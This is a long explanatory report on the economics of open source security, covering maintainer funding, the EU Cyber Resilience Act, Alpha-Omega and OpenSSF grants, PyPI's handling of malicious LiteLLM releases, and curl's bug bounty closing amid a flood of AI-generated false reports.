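Account security is closer to the weakest-link case, where *F* is the smallest effort. An attacker needs only one maintainer's credentials to publish a malicious release, so another maintainer's precautions may not help. In Varian's model, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so the person with the least to gain per unit of effort determines how much effort everyone makes. Larger groups are less secure because they are more likely to include such a person. For example, if a program depends on 300 accounts, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 26 percent.

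Money for account security should go to the worst-protected accounts, for example as free security keys or help setting up short-lived credentials. A registry can also require a minimum level of security for every account, as PyPI did with two-factor authentication. Such a requirement costs much less than paying each maintainer to follow good security practices.

Shared tools fit the best-shot case, where *F* is the largest effort. Hugging Face developed safetensors, and everyone else can use it, so a second, slightly worse format would add little. As with total effort, Varian finds that one participant does the work and the others benefit without contributing. A funder should usually fund one capable team properly instead of dividing the money among ten. But the model assumes everyone knows what each effort will achieve. When nobody knows which design will work, funding two or three attempts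 can make sense.

Varian also considers what happens when one participant can hold back before the others act. A large company that knows volunteers will do some of the work may contribute nothing and accept the lower level of security that results. Many companies seem to treat open source this way, although a company with enough at stake may still pay for everything itself.

He also adds an attacker to the model. If defence costs less than attack, relative to what each side stands to gain, the attacker gives up. If attack is relatively cheaper, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. AI makes it cheaper for both sides to find flaws, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that many maintainers can't afford to run the tools that attackers and rich companies use.

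### What open source is worth

The best-known estimates of the value of open source software are in a Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They calculated what it would cost to replace the software, because multiplying price by sales doesn't work when software is free. According to The Decoder, they combined a census of open source code in companies' products with data on the code that companies use on their websites.

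*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) estimates that writing all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion (the supply-side value). If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion (the demand-side value). Estimates of the demand-side value range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

Willison (2025) also quotes the abstract's estimate that firms would need to spend "3.5 times more on software" without open source. The figures fit better if this means 3.5 times as much in total. Global software spending in 2020 was $3.4 trillion, according to The Decoder, and adding $8.8 trillion would make it about 3.6 times as large.

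The main weakness of the $8.8 trillion estimate is its assumption that every firm would write its own copy of the software. A few companies would instead write it and sell it to the others, some firms would share the work, and some would do without. Most of the figure is the cost of writing the same programs thousands of times, so it greatly overstates what users would be willing to pay. It is an even worse estimate of what they would gain from better security. GitHub still lists it as the "demand-side value to global economy" in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*, a call for public money.

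About 3,000 programmers created 96 percent of the demand-side value of open source software. Paying 3,000 people $200,000 a year would cost $600 million, less than 0.02 percent of global software spending in 2020. This is only a rough guide, because some of those programmers have moved on and others are already paid by employers for this work. But it suggests that getting users to share the cost is a bigger problem than the cost itself.

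### What maintainers earn, and their time for security

The latest broad figures on maintainers' pay seem to be from 2024. Tidelift, a company that sold subscriptions to businesses and paid maintainers from the proceeds, found that 60 percent of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* (2024) reports that 44 percent were unpaid and would appreciate pay, while 16 percent didn't want any. Money alone won't get more work out of that 16 percent, who may not want the deadlines and obligations that come with a contract.

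| Source of income | Share of maintainers |
|---|---|
| Donation programmes | 25% |
| Salary, with maintenance as part of the job | 24% |
| Direct payments from companies other than their employer | 5% |
| Direct payments from individuals | 5% |
| Open source foundations | 3% |
| Governments and other public bodies | 1% |

The table doesn't show how much anyone received, which could range from the price of a monthly coffee in donations to a salary that pays for years of work. *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, from Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency, reports on the agency's 2024 survey of more than 500 maintainers. A third received nothing for their work, and another 30 percent earned too little from it to live on. According to GitHub, a third of those surveyed were the only maintainer of their project.

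Well-known projects also lack money and maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes an October 2026 report in which 11 of 23 critical projects had only one or two maintainers. Nick Wellnhofer stepped down in September 2025 after maintaining libxml2, a widely used XML library, for years with little income from it.

Maintainers in Tidelift's survey spent 11 percent of their maintenance time on security in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2021. For someone who works on a project for ten hours a week, that is 66 minutes a week. By Stenberg's estimate, a security report takes curl's team between 1.5 and 12 hours, so one report could use up more than a month of that time. An earlier survey by OpenSSF and Harvard, covered in BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time*, found a lower share, 2.27 percent. It included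 ordinary contributors, who wouldn't usually handle security reports, and they showed little wish to do more security work.

In the newest survey, which covers workload rather than pay, the Linux Foundation asked 234 contributors and maintainers about AI-assisted contributions. They estimated that about a quarter of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). Maintainers of these large projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality. The question combined low-quality and AI-generated changes, so the figures don't show how many were low-quality.

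Paid maintainers report better security. In Tidelift's survey, 66 percent of them had a plan for disclosing vulnerabilities, compared with 43 percent of unpaid maintainers. They were also more likely to provide signed releases with provenance (50 versus 28 percent) and to have reviews by more than one person (53 versus 27 percent). Some of the difference is probably because companies prefer to pay for projects that are already well run, and Tidelift had a commercial interest in the result. More money doesn't necessarily bring in more people, either. *What public money does to open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study of four publicly funded projects that found much more activity but hardly any new contributors.

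### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Foundation grants, bug bounties and maintenance contracts all depend on someone choosing to pay. A government can instead make the companies that profit from software responsible for its security. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does this for "products with digital elements", which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It takes effect in stages:

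| Who | Main duties | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturers | Assess risks, check the components they use, repair vulnerabilities and supply security updates | No, from 11 December 2027 |
| Open source stewards | Keep a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain problems | No, from 11 December 2027 |

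A manufacturer is, roughly, a company that puts a product on the market under its own name. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a reportable event and fuller details within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products already on sale. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* adds that a known flaw doesn't trigger them if nobody has exploited it.

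Severe incidents include malicious code running in a product or on its users' systems. The October attack on LiteLLM came almost six weeks after the reporting duty began. A company that sold a product containing LiteLLM 1.107.0 in the EU would therefore probably have had to report the incident within 24 hours of learning that the malware had run.

A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides lasting support for particular open source software meant for commercial use. Many foundations will qualify, and some companies may too. Fermigier (2026) notes in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the English version of the law appears to stop a manufacturer from being a steward of any software, while the French version only stops it from being both for the same product. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, but it is more permissive than either version. It lets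 a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free edition.

A manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while stewards don't face fines for any breach.

### How the law could move money to maintainers

The Act makes unrepaired flaws more expensive for manufacturers. Suppose it adds $2,000, through possible fines and emergency work, to the expected cost of leaving the flaw in place for each of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example. Each firm would then gain $2,100 from the $20,000 repair. No firm would pay for it alone, but ten firms could split the cost and each come out $100 ahead. Without the law, more than 200 firms would have to split the cost for each to come out ahead. Free riding remains, because every firm would still prefer to let others pay, but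 ten firms can reach an agreement far more easily than 200.

Firms can also meet their duties by maintaining and repairing private copies of open source projects, known as private forks. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a survey report for the Linux Foundation, gives an average of 86 private forks per organisation and $258,000 of labour per release cycle, or about $3,000 per fork. A firm that gets its changes accepted by the original project no longer has to reapply them to every new version, so contributing can be cheaper even if competitors benefit. From December 2027, Article 13(6) of the Act will also require manufacturers to tell a component's maintainers about vulnerabilities they find in it and to share any fix they have written. This should move some of the repair work, though perhaps not money, to the original projects.

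Lawson also analysed 12,863 projects and found that those with contributors from more organisations tended to be more secure. The report concludes that investing in such projects helps manufacturers comply. That is plausible, but organisations may prefer to contribute to projects that are already well maintained.

Another route is a voluntary security attestation, a formal assessment of whether an open source project meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Manufacturers have to check the components they use, and one assessment could save hundreds of them from checking the same library. A steward could charge for the assessment and spend the income on maintenance. The Act lets the Commission create attestation programmes (Springlex, *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software*, 2024), but none existed by September 2026, according to Fermigier.

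Varian's model gives some support to this approach. For weakest-link problems, he finds that making people pay for every failure generally doesn't produce the right amount of care. A negligence rule can, because it penalises only those who fall below a set standard. The Act similarly imposes fines for breaking its requirements, not for suffering an attack. For total-effort problems, Varian would fine whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. In open source that may well be an unpaid maintainer, who would probably quit if threatened with a fine. Participants in his model can't quit, but maintainers can, so it makes sense to put the duty on manufacturers, who have the money to pay them.

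The Act will put uneven pressure on AI companies. It covers remote processing that forms part of a product, but not web services in general. A company that sells an assistant only through its website may therefore have no duties under the Act, even if it uses the same open source libraries as a company that sells software for customers to install.

### Maintainers' objections

When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, many open source developers feared that it would treat volunteers like commercial suppliers. The dispute was mostly about what counted as commercial activity. The final text and the July guidance largely settle it in the volunteers' favour, as individual contributors and projects that don't make money from their software fall outside these duties. Alden (2025), in *Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, credits the change to lobbying by Mozilla and several open source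 foundations. Some of the worry remains. In Lawson's survey, 61 percent of non-commercial developers were unsure of their status under the Act, and the Commission can revise its guidance.

Maintainers also have reason to expect more unpaid work. A manufacturer that traces an attack to an open source library has only 24 hours to send its first warning, so it will want quick answers from the library's maintainers. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) correctly says that the manufacturer remains responsible and that the September deadline doesn't create a reporting duty for projects, but dozens of companies could still write to the same volunteer on the same morning. A project could publish one statement for all of them and offer further help for a fee.

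A harder objection to answer is that the Act does not oblige manufacturers to pay the maintainers they depend on, and Fermigier lists who pays them among the problems the law leaves open. Supporters can point to the cost of private forks, but 51 percent of manufacturers in Lawson's survey still relied passively on the original projects for security fixes. The survey was done in early 2026, before any of the duties applied, and only 41 percent of manufacturers expected to comply fully by December 2027. Many may not look for maintainers to pay until that deadline is close.

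## What security foundations fund and build

A better registry or a free signing tool protects thousands of projects at once, including those whose maintainers never ask for help. Several nonprofit foundations therefore pool companies' money and spend it on tools, registries and security staff that many projects share. The sums are small. Alpha-Omega, one of the main funds, paid out a little over $7 million in 2025, about 1 percent of the $600 million a year it might cost to pay the 3,000 programmers who created most of open source's value.

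### From Heartbleed to Alpha-Omega

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message, state its length, and ask the server to repeat it, but OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive tens of thousands of characters from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and private keys. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and got roughly $2,000 a year in donations.

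The Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative that month. About a dozen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the initiative used some of the money to pay OpenSSL developers. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged this work with similar efforts to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In December 2021, companies were struggling to repair Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library. Alpha-Omega started in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, according to its *Reports*.

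In *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)*, Helen Woeste writes that security funding usually rises after a disaster and then quickly declines. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that organises security audits and has campaigned for such funding for a decade. Alpha-Omega has avoided this decline so far, as its yearly spending has grown since 2022.

### What OpenSSF does

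OpenSSF mainly writes standards, builds tools and trains developers. Member companies pay dues, and those that pay most get seats on its governing board. A technical council, partly elected by contributors, oversees the working groups. In 2025 OpenSSF had 117 member organisations, ten working groups and 32 technical projects, with more than 267 active contributors, according to OpenSSF (2026). The council's own grants are modest, totalling $663,248 for 14 projects, an average of about $47,000 (OpenSSF, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

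Its Scorecard program gives a public repository marks from 0 to 10 for security habits such as reviewing code and protecting the main branch. It then calculates an average in which a critical habit has a weight of 10, a high-risk one 7.5, a medium-risk one 5 and a low-risk one 2.5. Suppose a project gets 10 for avoiding dangerous build jobs (critical), 8 each for code review and branch protection (both high-risk), and 0 for pinning its build tools (medium-risk). Its average over these four checks is

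(10 × 10 + 7.5 × 8 + 7.5 × 8 + 5 × 0) ÷ 30 = 7.3

That looks respectable, although the project has made the same mistake that let the altered Trivy into LiteLLM's pipeline. A company choosing a package should therefore read the individual scores. Scorecard can't detect a dishonest maintainer like Jia Tan, who could follow most of the recommended practices.

OpenSSF's free courses had nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025, including more than 5,700 in a course on the Cyber Resilience Act. OpenSSF's report gives no figure for how many people changed how they work. It now also offers a course on developing software securely with AI. OpenSSF's AI security working group produced the Model Signing standard, and in 2026 the foundation took in OSS-CRS, an AI bug-finding project, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*.

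Tabatha DiDomenico, a security engineer at G-Research, summarised two practitioner sessions for a 2026 conference talk. Participants said that many more developers know about these tools than use them, and described confusion over the number of security badges a project can earn. They also distrusted the component inventories (SBOMs) that they themselves generated. A company with one security engineer often didn't know which tool to start with. Better defaults, such as Dependabot's cooldown, might solve that problem, but more tools won't.

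### Guidance from CoSAI and OWASP

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) concentrates more on advice than on grants. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies founded it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body. One of its working groups covers the AI supply chain, including how to sign models and record their origin. CoSAI can get large companies to agree on a common method, but volunteers still have to find time to apply it.

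OWASP has published security guidance for web developers since the early 2000s, and anyone can take part. Its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes supply-chain weaknesses and the poisoning of data and models. The list helps a team decide what to check, but its ranking reflects expert judgement and doesn't show which attack is most likely to hit a particular company. OWASP also runs CycloneDX, a format for component inventories.

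### How Alpha-Omega chooses projects

Alpha-Omega's name refers to its two original methods. "Alpha" meant working closely with the maintainers of a few critical projects, and "Omega" meant using automated tools to search at least 10,000 widely used projects for serious flaws. Most of its reported money has gone to people, audits and registries.

The fund used to accept applications at any time, which made waiting times unpredictable and spread the money unevenly, according to Alpha-Omega. It now makes decisions four times a year, in a process that takes three months:

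1. In the first month, a project fills in a short form.
2. In the second, suitable applicants work with someone from the fund to write a proposal. They explain why the project is critical, what they want to improve and how they will measure success.
3. In the third, the fund decides and pays.

Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* says that funding decisions depend heavily on how much the money would improve security and how well Alpha-Omega and the applicant work together in the second month. The software must have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which excludes open-weight models released under a company's own restrictive terms. Agreements contain few deadlines or fixed outcomes. Recipients report publicly every month, and further funding depends on "meaningful progress".

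These loose terms suit security work because an auditor can't promise to find a certain number of flaws, and a maintainer who discovers a more urgent problem can switch to it. But if nobody set a measure of success in advance, the fund can't easily show that a grant succeeded, so the applicant's own proposal matters a great deal.

The table combines the totals with examples from Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients*:

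| Year | Total grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.06 million in listed grants | Eclipse Foundation $550,000; Rust Foundation $460,000; Python Software Foundation $400,000 |
| 2023 | Over $2.8 million | Prossimo, which rewrites critical software in safer languages, $530,000; OpenSSL code review $127,000 |
| 2024 | Nearly $4.5 million or nearly $6 million | Eclipse Foundation $900,000; Prossimo $780,000; RubyGems $250,000 |
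| 2025 | Over $7 million | OpenJS, a JavaScript foundation, $580,000 |

The 2023 total comes from OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024). For 2024, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF published almost identical summaries, but Alpha-Omega gives the lower total and OpenSSF the higher one. The amounts listed for that year add up to $3.74 million, excluding the Linux kernel grant, whose size is not given. The higher total would require more than $2 million in unlisted amounts.

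The 2025 figures also differ, probably because the smaller one excludes audits. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* reports spending of over $7 million, including more than $3.5 million on security engineers at foundations, $1.75 million on registries and $1.25 million on over 60 audits. OpenSSF reports that Alpha-Omega invested $5.8 million in 14 projects and mentions the audits separately. Subtracting the cost of the audits from $7 million leaves about $5.8 million.

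The 2025 audits cost about $21,000 each on average. The 2023 OpenSSL review cost nearly $16,000 a week for eight weeks of an engineer's time. At that rate, $21,000 would pay for six or seven working days, which is enough to examine a small library or one risky part of a large program.

### Security staff at the Python Software Foundation

The Python Software Foundation (PSF), the nonprofit that runs PyPI, used its $400,000 grant from 2022 for a security audit and to create the post of Security Developer-in-Residence, which Seth Larson has held since 2023. In 2024 Alpha-Omega added $160,000 to continue the post, including work on component inventories, Python's release process and the team that answers vulnerability reports. Alpha-Omega also supports Mike Fiedler's post as PyPI's safety and security engineer.

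In 2024 Alpha-Omega also gave the security company Trail of Bits $192,400 to improve how PyPI handles deletions, uploads and project statuses. PyPI's own staff had already introduced one of those statuses, quarantine.

When attackers published the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases in March 2026, Fiedler and Larson contacted the maintainers of both packages. According to PyPI, they helped each team remove the releases and replace stolen tokens, and recommended Trusted Publishing, which both projects then adopted. The grant therefore paid for people who knew the registry, were available during a weekday attack and could still help after the quarantine.

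Estimating how much harm they prevented is harder. The malicious LiteLLM versions were getting about 780 downloads a minute, so every extra hour before quarantine would have added roughly 47,000 downloads. If volunteers would have taken two hours longer, the paid response prevented about 94,000 downloads. But nobody knows how long volunteers would have taken, and they might have reacted just as quickly to 13 reports about such a well-known package. Paid staff also couldn't do much in the first 79 minutes, before anyone had reported the malware.

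The stronger argument for funding the posts is that their holders work on the registry between attacks. PyPI could quarantine telnyx automatically because it had already set up a pool of trusted reporters. Volunteers with other jobs would have had less time to build and maintain such a system. The grants cover several tasks, so dividing them by the number of attacks stopped wouldn't give a useful cost per attack.

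### The $12.5 million grant

On 17 March 2026, a week before the LiteLLM attack, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the money came from five corporate groups, which may have paid equal shares.

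The money is meant to help maintainers deal with AI-generated vulnerability reports and fix the flaws that are real. Alpha-Omega wants at least 10,000 critical projects to use advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get the same tools, and at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and be able to use them. If all the money went to those 10,000 projects, each would get $1,250, which buys less than half a day of an auditor's time at the OpenSSL price. The fund will therefore have to rely mostly on shared tools and advice.

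Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, warned in the announcement that grants by themselves won't relieve open source security teams of the extra work AI tools have brought them. He added that OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers with triage, so he was arguing for help with the work as well as money. A grant can pay for the review of a report only once somebody finds a reviewer with the right knowledge and the project's trust.

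Techzine's *Linux Foundation Receives $12.5 Million for Open Source Security* noted that the announcement had few practical details and didn't say when results would appear. Some of the details emerged in May, when Alpha-Omega began placing Security Engineers in Residence, or SEIRs, with open source communities. An organisation such as the Rust Foundation hires the engineer, and Alpha-Omega pays. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, the engineers check findings before passing them on, help write fixes and step in when urgent reports arrive. Swillus reports in *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation* that there were 30 SEIRs by June.

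Neither organisation seems to have published how much of the $12.5 million it has spent. Thirty full-time engineers at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, so the whole grant would pay their salaries for less than three years. Some of the engineers work part-time, which would make the money last longer, but the grant also has to pay for tools and training.

### What the new engineers have done

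Drupal, a system for running websites, has published the most detailed results. Its rules don't allow engineers to approve their own fixes. One full-time engineer would probably have produced work faster than volunteers could review it, so the Drupal Association used its grant to pay several people part-time. In *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, Farriss describes one person who mainly writes fixes, two who review them and one who looks after the servers and build pipelines. Both reviewers came from the existing volunteer team.

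In the first six weeks, they resolved ten security issues. The proposal had promised at least eight in six months, so either they worked very quickly or the target was low. They also built a tool that sorts about 40,000 old emails to the security team and flags duplicates. It runs an open-weight model on their own machines so that details of unpublished flaws stay there.

By the end of October, the initiative had handled 256 advisories in five months, according to Alpha-Omega. That is about 51 a month, compared with ten in the first six weeks, a rate of fewer than ten a month. The team may be repairing many more old flaws, AI users may be reporting many more, or both. Either way, the volunteers would otherwise have had to handle most of the reports alone.

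OSTIF has six full-time researchers who check reports for projects with little support. Woeste described a backlog of about 450 issues, or 75 per researcher. Curl's team needs 1.5 to 12 hours to triage each issue. At that rate, each OSTIF researcher would need three weeks to five months to check their share, before any repairs. Other grants pay for an AI security engineer at the Eclipse Foundation and a security team at the PHP Foundation, which began by asking developers what they needed and recruiting volunteers.

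AI software gets less of this help than the funders' business might suggest. The communities with resident engineers include Rust, PHP, Node.js and the Linux kernel, but no AI framework or model hub, and none of these engineers has the job of checking the models that people download. Alpha-Omega has paid for an audit of vLLM, a program for running language models, which the German firm X41 D-Sec and OSTIF completed in October 2026. AI developers also benefit from safer general software, since vLLM runs on Linux and developers install it from PyPI.

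### Counting work and measuring harm

Foundations mostly report what they paid for. For 2025, OpenSSF reported 60 funded projects, six threat models (descriptions of how someone might attack a program), five systems for testing programs with malformed data, and 52 repaired vulnerabilities. If the $1.25 million spent on audits paid for all of this, the average cost was about $24,000 per repair, though the testing systems may find more flaws later.

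It is hard to say whether 52 repairs is a good result. An average of less than one per project could mean the projects were already in good condition, or that the audits were too short to find much. The total also doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Repairing one OpenSSL flaw that attackers were about to exploit could justify the whole programme, while 52 minor repairs in rarely used features might have prevented no attacks.

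Changes to shared systems are more convincing because they affect every later release. AWS credits Alpha-Omega's 2025 grants with helping the Rust Foundation deploy Trusted Publishing on Rust's package registry. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes a safer release pipeline at the Apache Software Foundation, but only six of the foundation's project committees were testing it then.

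A registry could measure the benefit of such a change by comparing the number of hijacked packages before and after it. Attackers also change their methods, so a fair comparison would include similar packages that hadn't adopted the change. No independent study of this kind seems to exist for OpenSSF or Alpha-Omega. Some useful figures already exist, such as PyPI's times from upload to quarantine, and Alpha-Omega could ask every registry it funds to publish the same figures. For vulnerabilities, the most useful measure would be how long users remain exposed, including the time they take to install the fix.

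Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* quotes a count of 88,601 CVE records between January and 29 October 2026, up 125 percent on the same period of 2025. More published vulnerabilities could be a sign of success, because people found and documented them, but each one also gives attackers a description to work from.

### Who decides, and who gets left out

Critics worry that large technology companies have too much say over which projects get money, and Alpha-Omega's structure gives them some reason to. Alpha-Omega is a "directed fund" whose founders describe Google, AWS and Microsoft as continuing stakeholders. OpenSSF has said this arrangement keeps decisions efficient and makes it easier to raise money. Companies are more willing to pay for software they use.

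The list of recipients is fairly reassuring, because Python, Rust, Node.js and the Linux kernel matter to millions of users besides these companies, and anyone can use the resulting repairs. Monthly public reports make it harder to use a grant for one company's private purposes. But the reports don't list the applications the fund rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether a project that competes with a funder's product would get equal treatment.

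Small projects are at a disadvantage too. A foundation has staff who can write a proposal, attend monthly meetings and produce three blog posts about the grant. An unpaid maintainer who spends about an hour a week on security could use up months of that time on the paperwork. The short first form helps, but the later steps still take work.

The fund's best reply is that small projects benefit without applying. Every package on PyPI gets the registry's protections, and OSTIF's researchers look specifically for undersupported projects. But packages with no one to approve a fix are still left out. Akrites, a coordination scheme launched in 2026, proposes to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages with no active maintainer, according to The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response*. Users would then have to trust a new group with the power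 to publish releases, which Jia Tan spent two years obtaining.

Recipients also need long-term funding. Farriss asks for a durable model owned by the community, because security work continues after a six-month grant ends. If Drupal's reviewers go back to volunteering while reports keep coming, the queue will grow again.

The sharpest complaint is that several funders sell the AI tools that are creating the extra work. Anthropic alone had sent maintainers 5,087 reports by early November. At 1.5 to 12 hours each, triage would take roughly 7,600 to 61,000 hours, worth $0.8 million to $6.1 million at $100 an hour. The $12.5 million could cover that, but it also has to go toward handling reports from everyone else, and this estimate excludes the cost of repairs.

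AWS acknowledges that AI-generated reports are overwhelming maintainers, and argues that the same models can help repair the flaws they find. Attackers can use these models too, so keeping quiet about a flaw wouldn't make it safe. That is a good reason to look for vulnerabilities, but not to send maintainers unchecked findings. Funders can check the findings themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

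## Paying people to find vulnerabilities

A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a valid vulnerability, so a project that can't afford its own security testers can get outside help and pay only for results. This worked well while a convincing report took days of skilled work. AI tools have made such reports very easy to write, and in 2026 several bug bounties for open source software shut down or stopped taking reports.

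### How a bounty runs

The organiser first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. curl's bounty covered the software but not the website, though people kept running scanners against the site and asking for money. The finder sends a private report, and the maintainers triage it. According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, the team typically took 36 hours to conclude that a report described a real security problem.

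The maintainers then rate the flaw's severity, which determines the reward. Around 2024, people who found flaws in curl got roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Finders therefore have a reason to argue for a higher rating. Stenberg writes that finders normally consider a flaw several degrees worse than the team does, and that the team sometimes had to overrule them. Payment comes last, and some programmes pay only after the project has released a fix.

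### The submitter's calculation

Suppose a report has a probability *p* of acceptance, the reward is *R*, and finding the flaw and writing the report costs the submitter *c* in time and money. If only money matters to the submitter, the report is worth sending when

*p × R > c*

so the break-even chance is *c ÷ R*. With a reward of $2,000 and a cost of $200, a report needs at least a 10 percent chance of acceptance. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $2, a chance of 0.1 percent is enough.

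The submitter's calculation doesn't include the maintainers' time. If triage takes three hours per report and 5 percent of reports are valid, the project spends 60 hours on triage for each valid report. If every report had only the 0.1 percent chance of being valid that makes a $2 guess worthwhile, the project would spend 3,000 hours. The actual average would be lower, because some people would still send good reports.

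Suppose a valid report is worth $20,000 to the software's users, and triaging a report takes three hours of maintainers' time at $100 an hour. The bounty is $2,000, but it doesn't affect the total gain because it only moves money from one party to another. A report that costs $2 to write is worth sending overall if its chance of being valid is above 1.5 percent ($302 ÷ $20,000), but the submitter will send it at anything above 0.1 percent ($2 ÷ $2,000). A report that costs $200 is worth sending overall above 2.5 percent ($500 ÷ $20,000), but the submitter won't do the work unless the chance is above 10 percent ($200 ÷ $2,000). The same bounty can therefore encourage too much guessing while paying too little for careful investigation. Changing the amount can't fix both problems, since raising it attracts more guesses and lowering it drives away more careful researchers.

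### What happened at curl

curl ran its bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each. The project received about seven reports for every confirmed vulnerability. At 1.5 to 12 hours of triage per report and $100 an hour, the full cost per vulnerability would be roughly $2,000 to $10,000. That is probably too high for the early years, when the team could dismiss most bad reports within minutes. It still compares well with the $24,000 or so per repair that Alpha-Omega's audits cost in 2025, though those audits also produced testing systems and threat models.

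By autumn 2024 the bounty had paid 27 people, and five of them had earned 69 percent of the money. One researcher, Harry Sintonen, had found 25 of the 69 rewarded flaws. Stenberg called the programme "an absolute and undisputed success" at that point, but warned that long, well-written false reports took far longer to assess than obvious rubbish.

Such reports became common in 2025. In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, none of which described a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of that month to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

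| Period | Reward | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | About $500 to $5,000 | 6 or 7 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | Still paid | 3 or 4 a week by September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | None | More than 1 a day by May | 15 to 16% |
| Late October 2026 | None | About 10 a day | Not yet known |

The September 2025 rate is from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The spring 2026 share is from *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts.

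Reports dropped sharply in February, and Stenberg hoped that ending the payments had worked. The number then rose well above its old level, even without payments, but the new reports were much better. During the bounty's first five and a half years, 35 percent of reports identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. In the first part of 2026 the figure was probably close to 60 percent, since *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share that were "just a bug" at about 43 percent.

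AI models improved during the same months, so it is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped. curl's brief move to GitHub probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the false reports didn't return when curl went back to HackerOne in March. Money also can't fully explain the earlier flood. In HackerOne's figures for the year before the closure, reports to other open source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly.

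Finders have reasons to report vulnerabilities even when a project has no bounty or ends the one it had. A CVE record with their name on it can help them get a job, and a company that sells an AI scanner can advertise the flaws it finds in famous software.

curl's maintainers have since tried other ways to limit the work. They accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. In Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, the answer to what would happen in an emergency was that the team would read about it in August. By late October about ten reports a day were arriving, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at an hour and a half each, those would take 15 hours a day.

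On 26 October curl began asking people to use its public issue tracker to report low- and medium-severity flaws. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes more people will share the work. Maintainers label each new report for assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. Attackers can also read about a flaw before curl's users have a fix, a risk Stenberg accepts only for flaws below high severity.

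The curl team also can't ignore minor flaws. If it refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else can assign it a number under the CVE programme's appeals process, and curl's users would then ask about it.

### The Internet Bug Bounty

curl could afford its rewards because another organisation paid most of them. The Internet Bug Bounty (IBB), which HackerOne runs, collected money from software companies and paid for flaws in open source projects that many of them used. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

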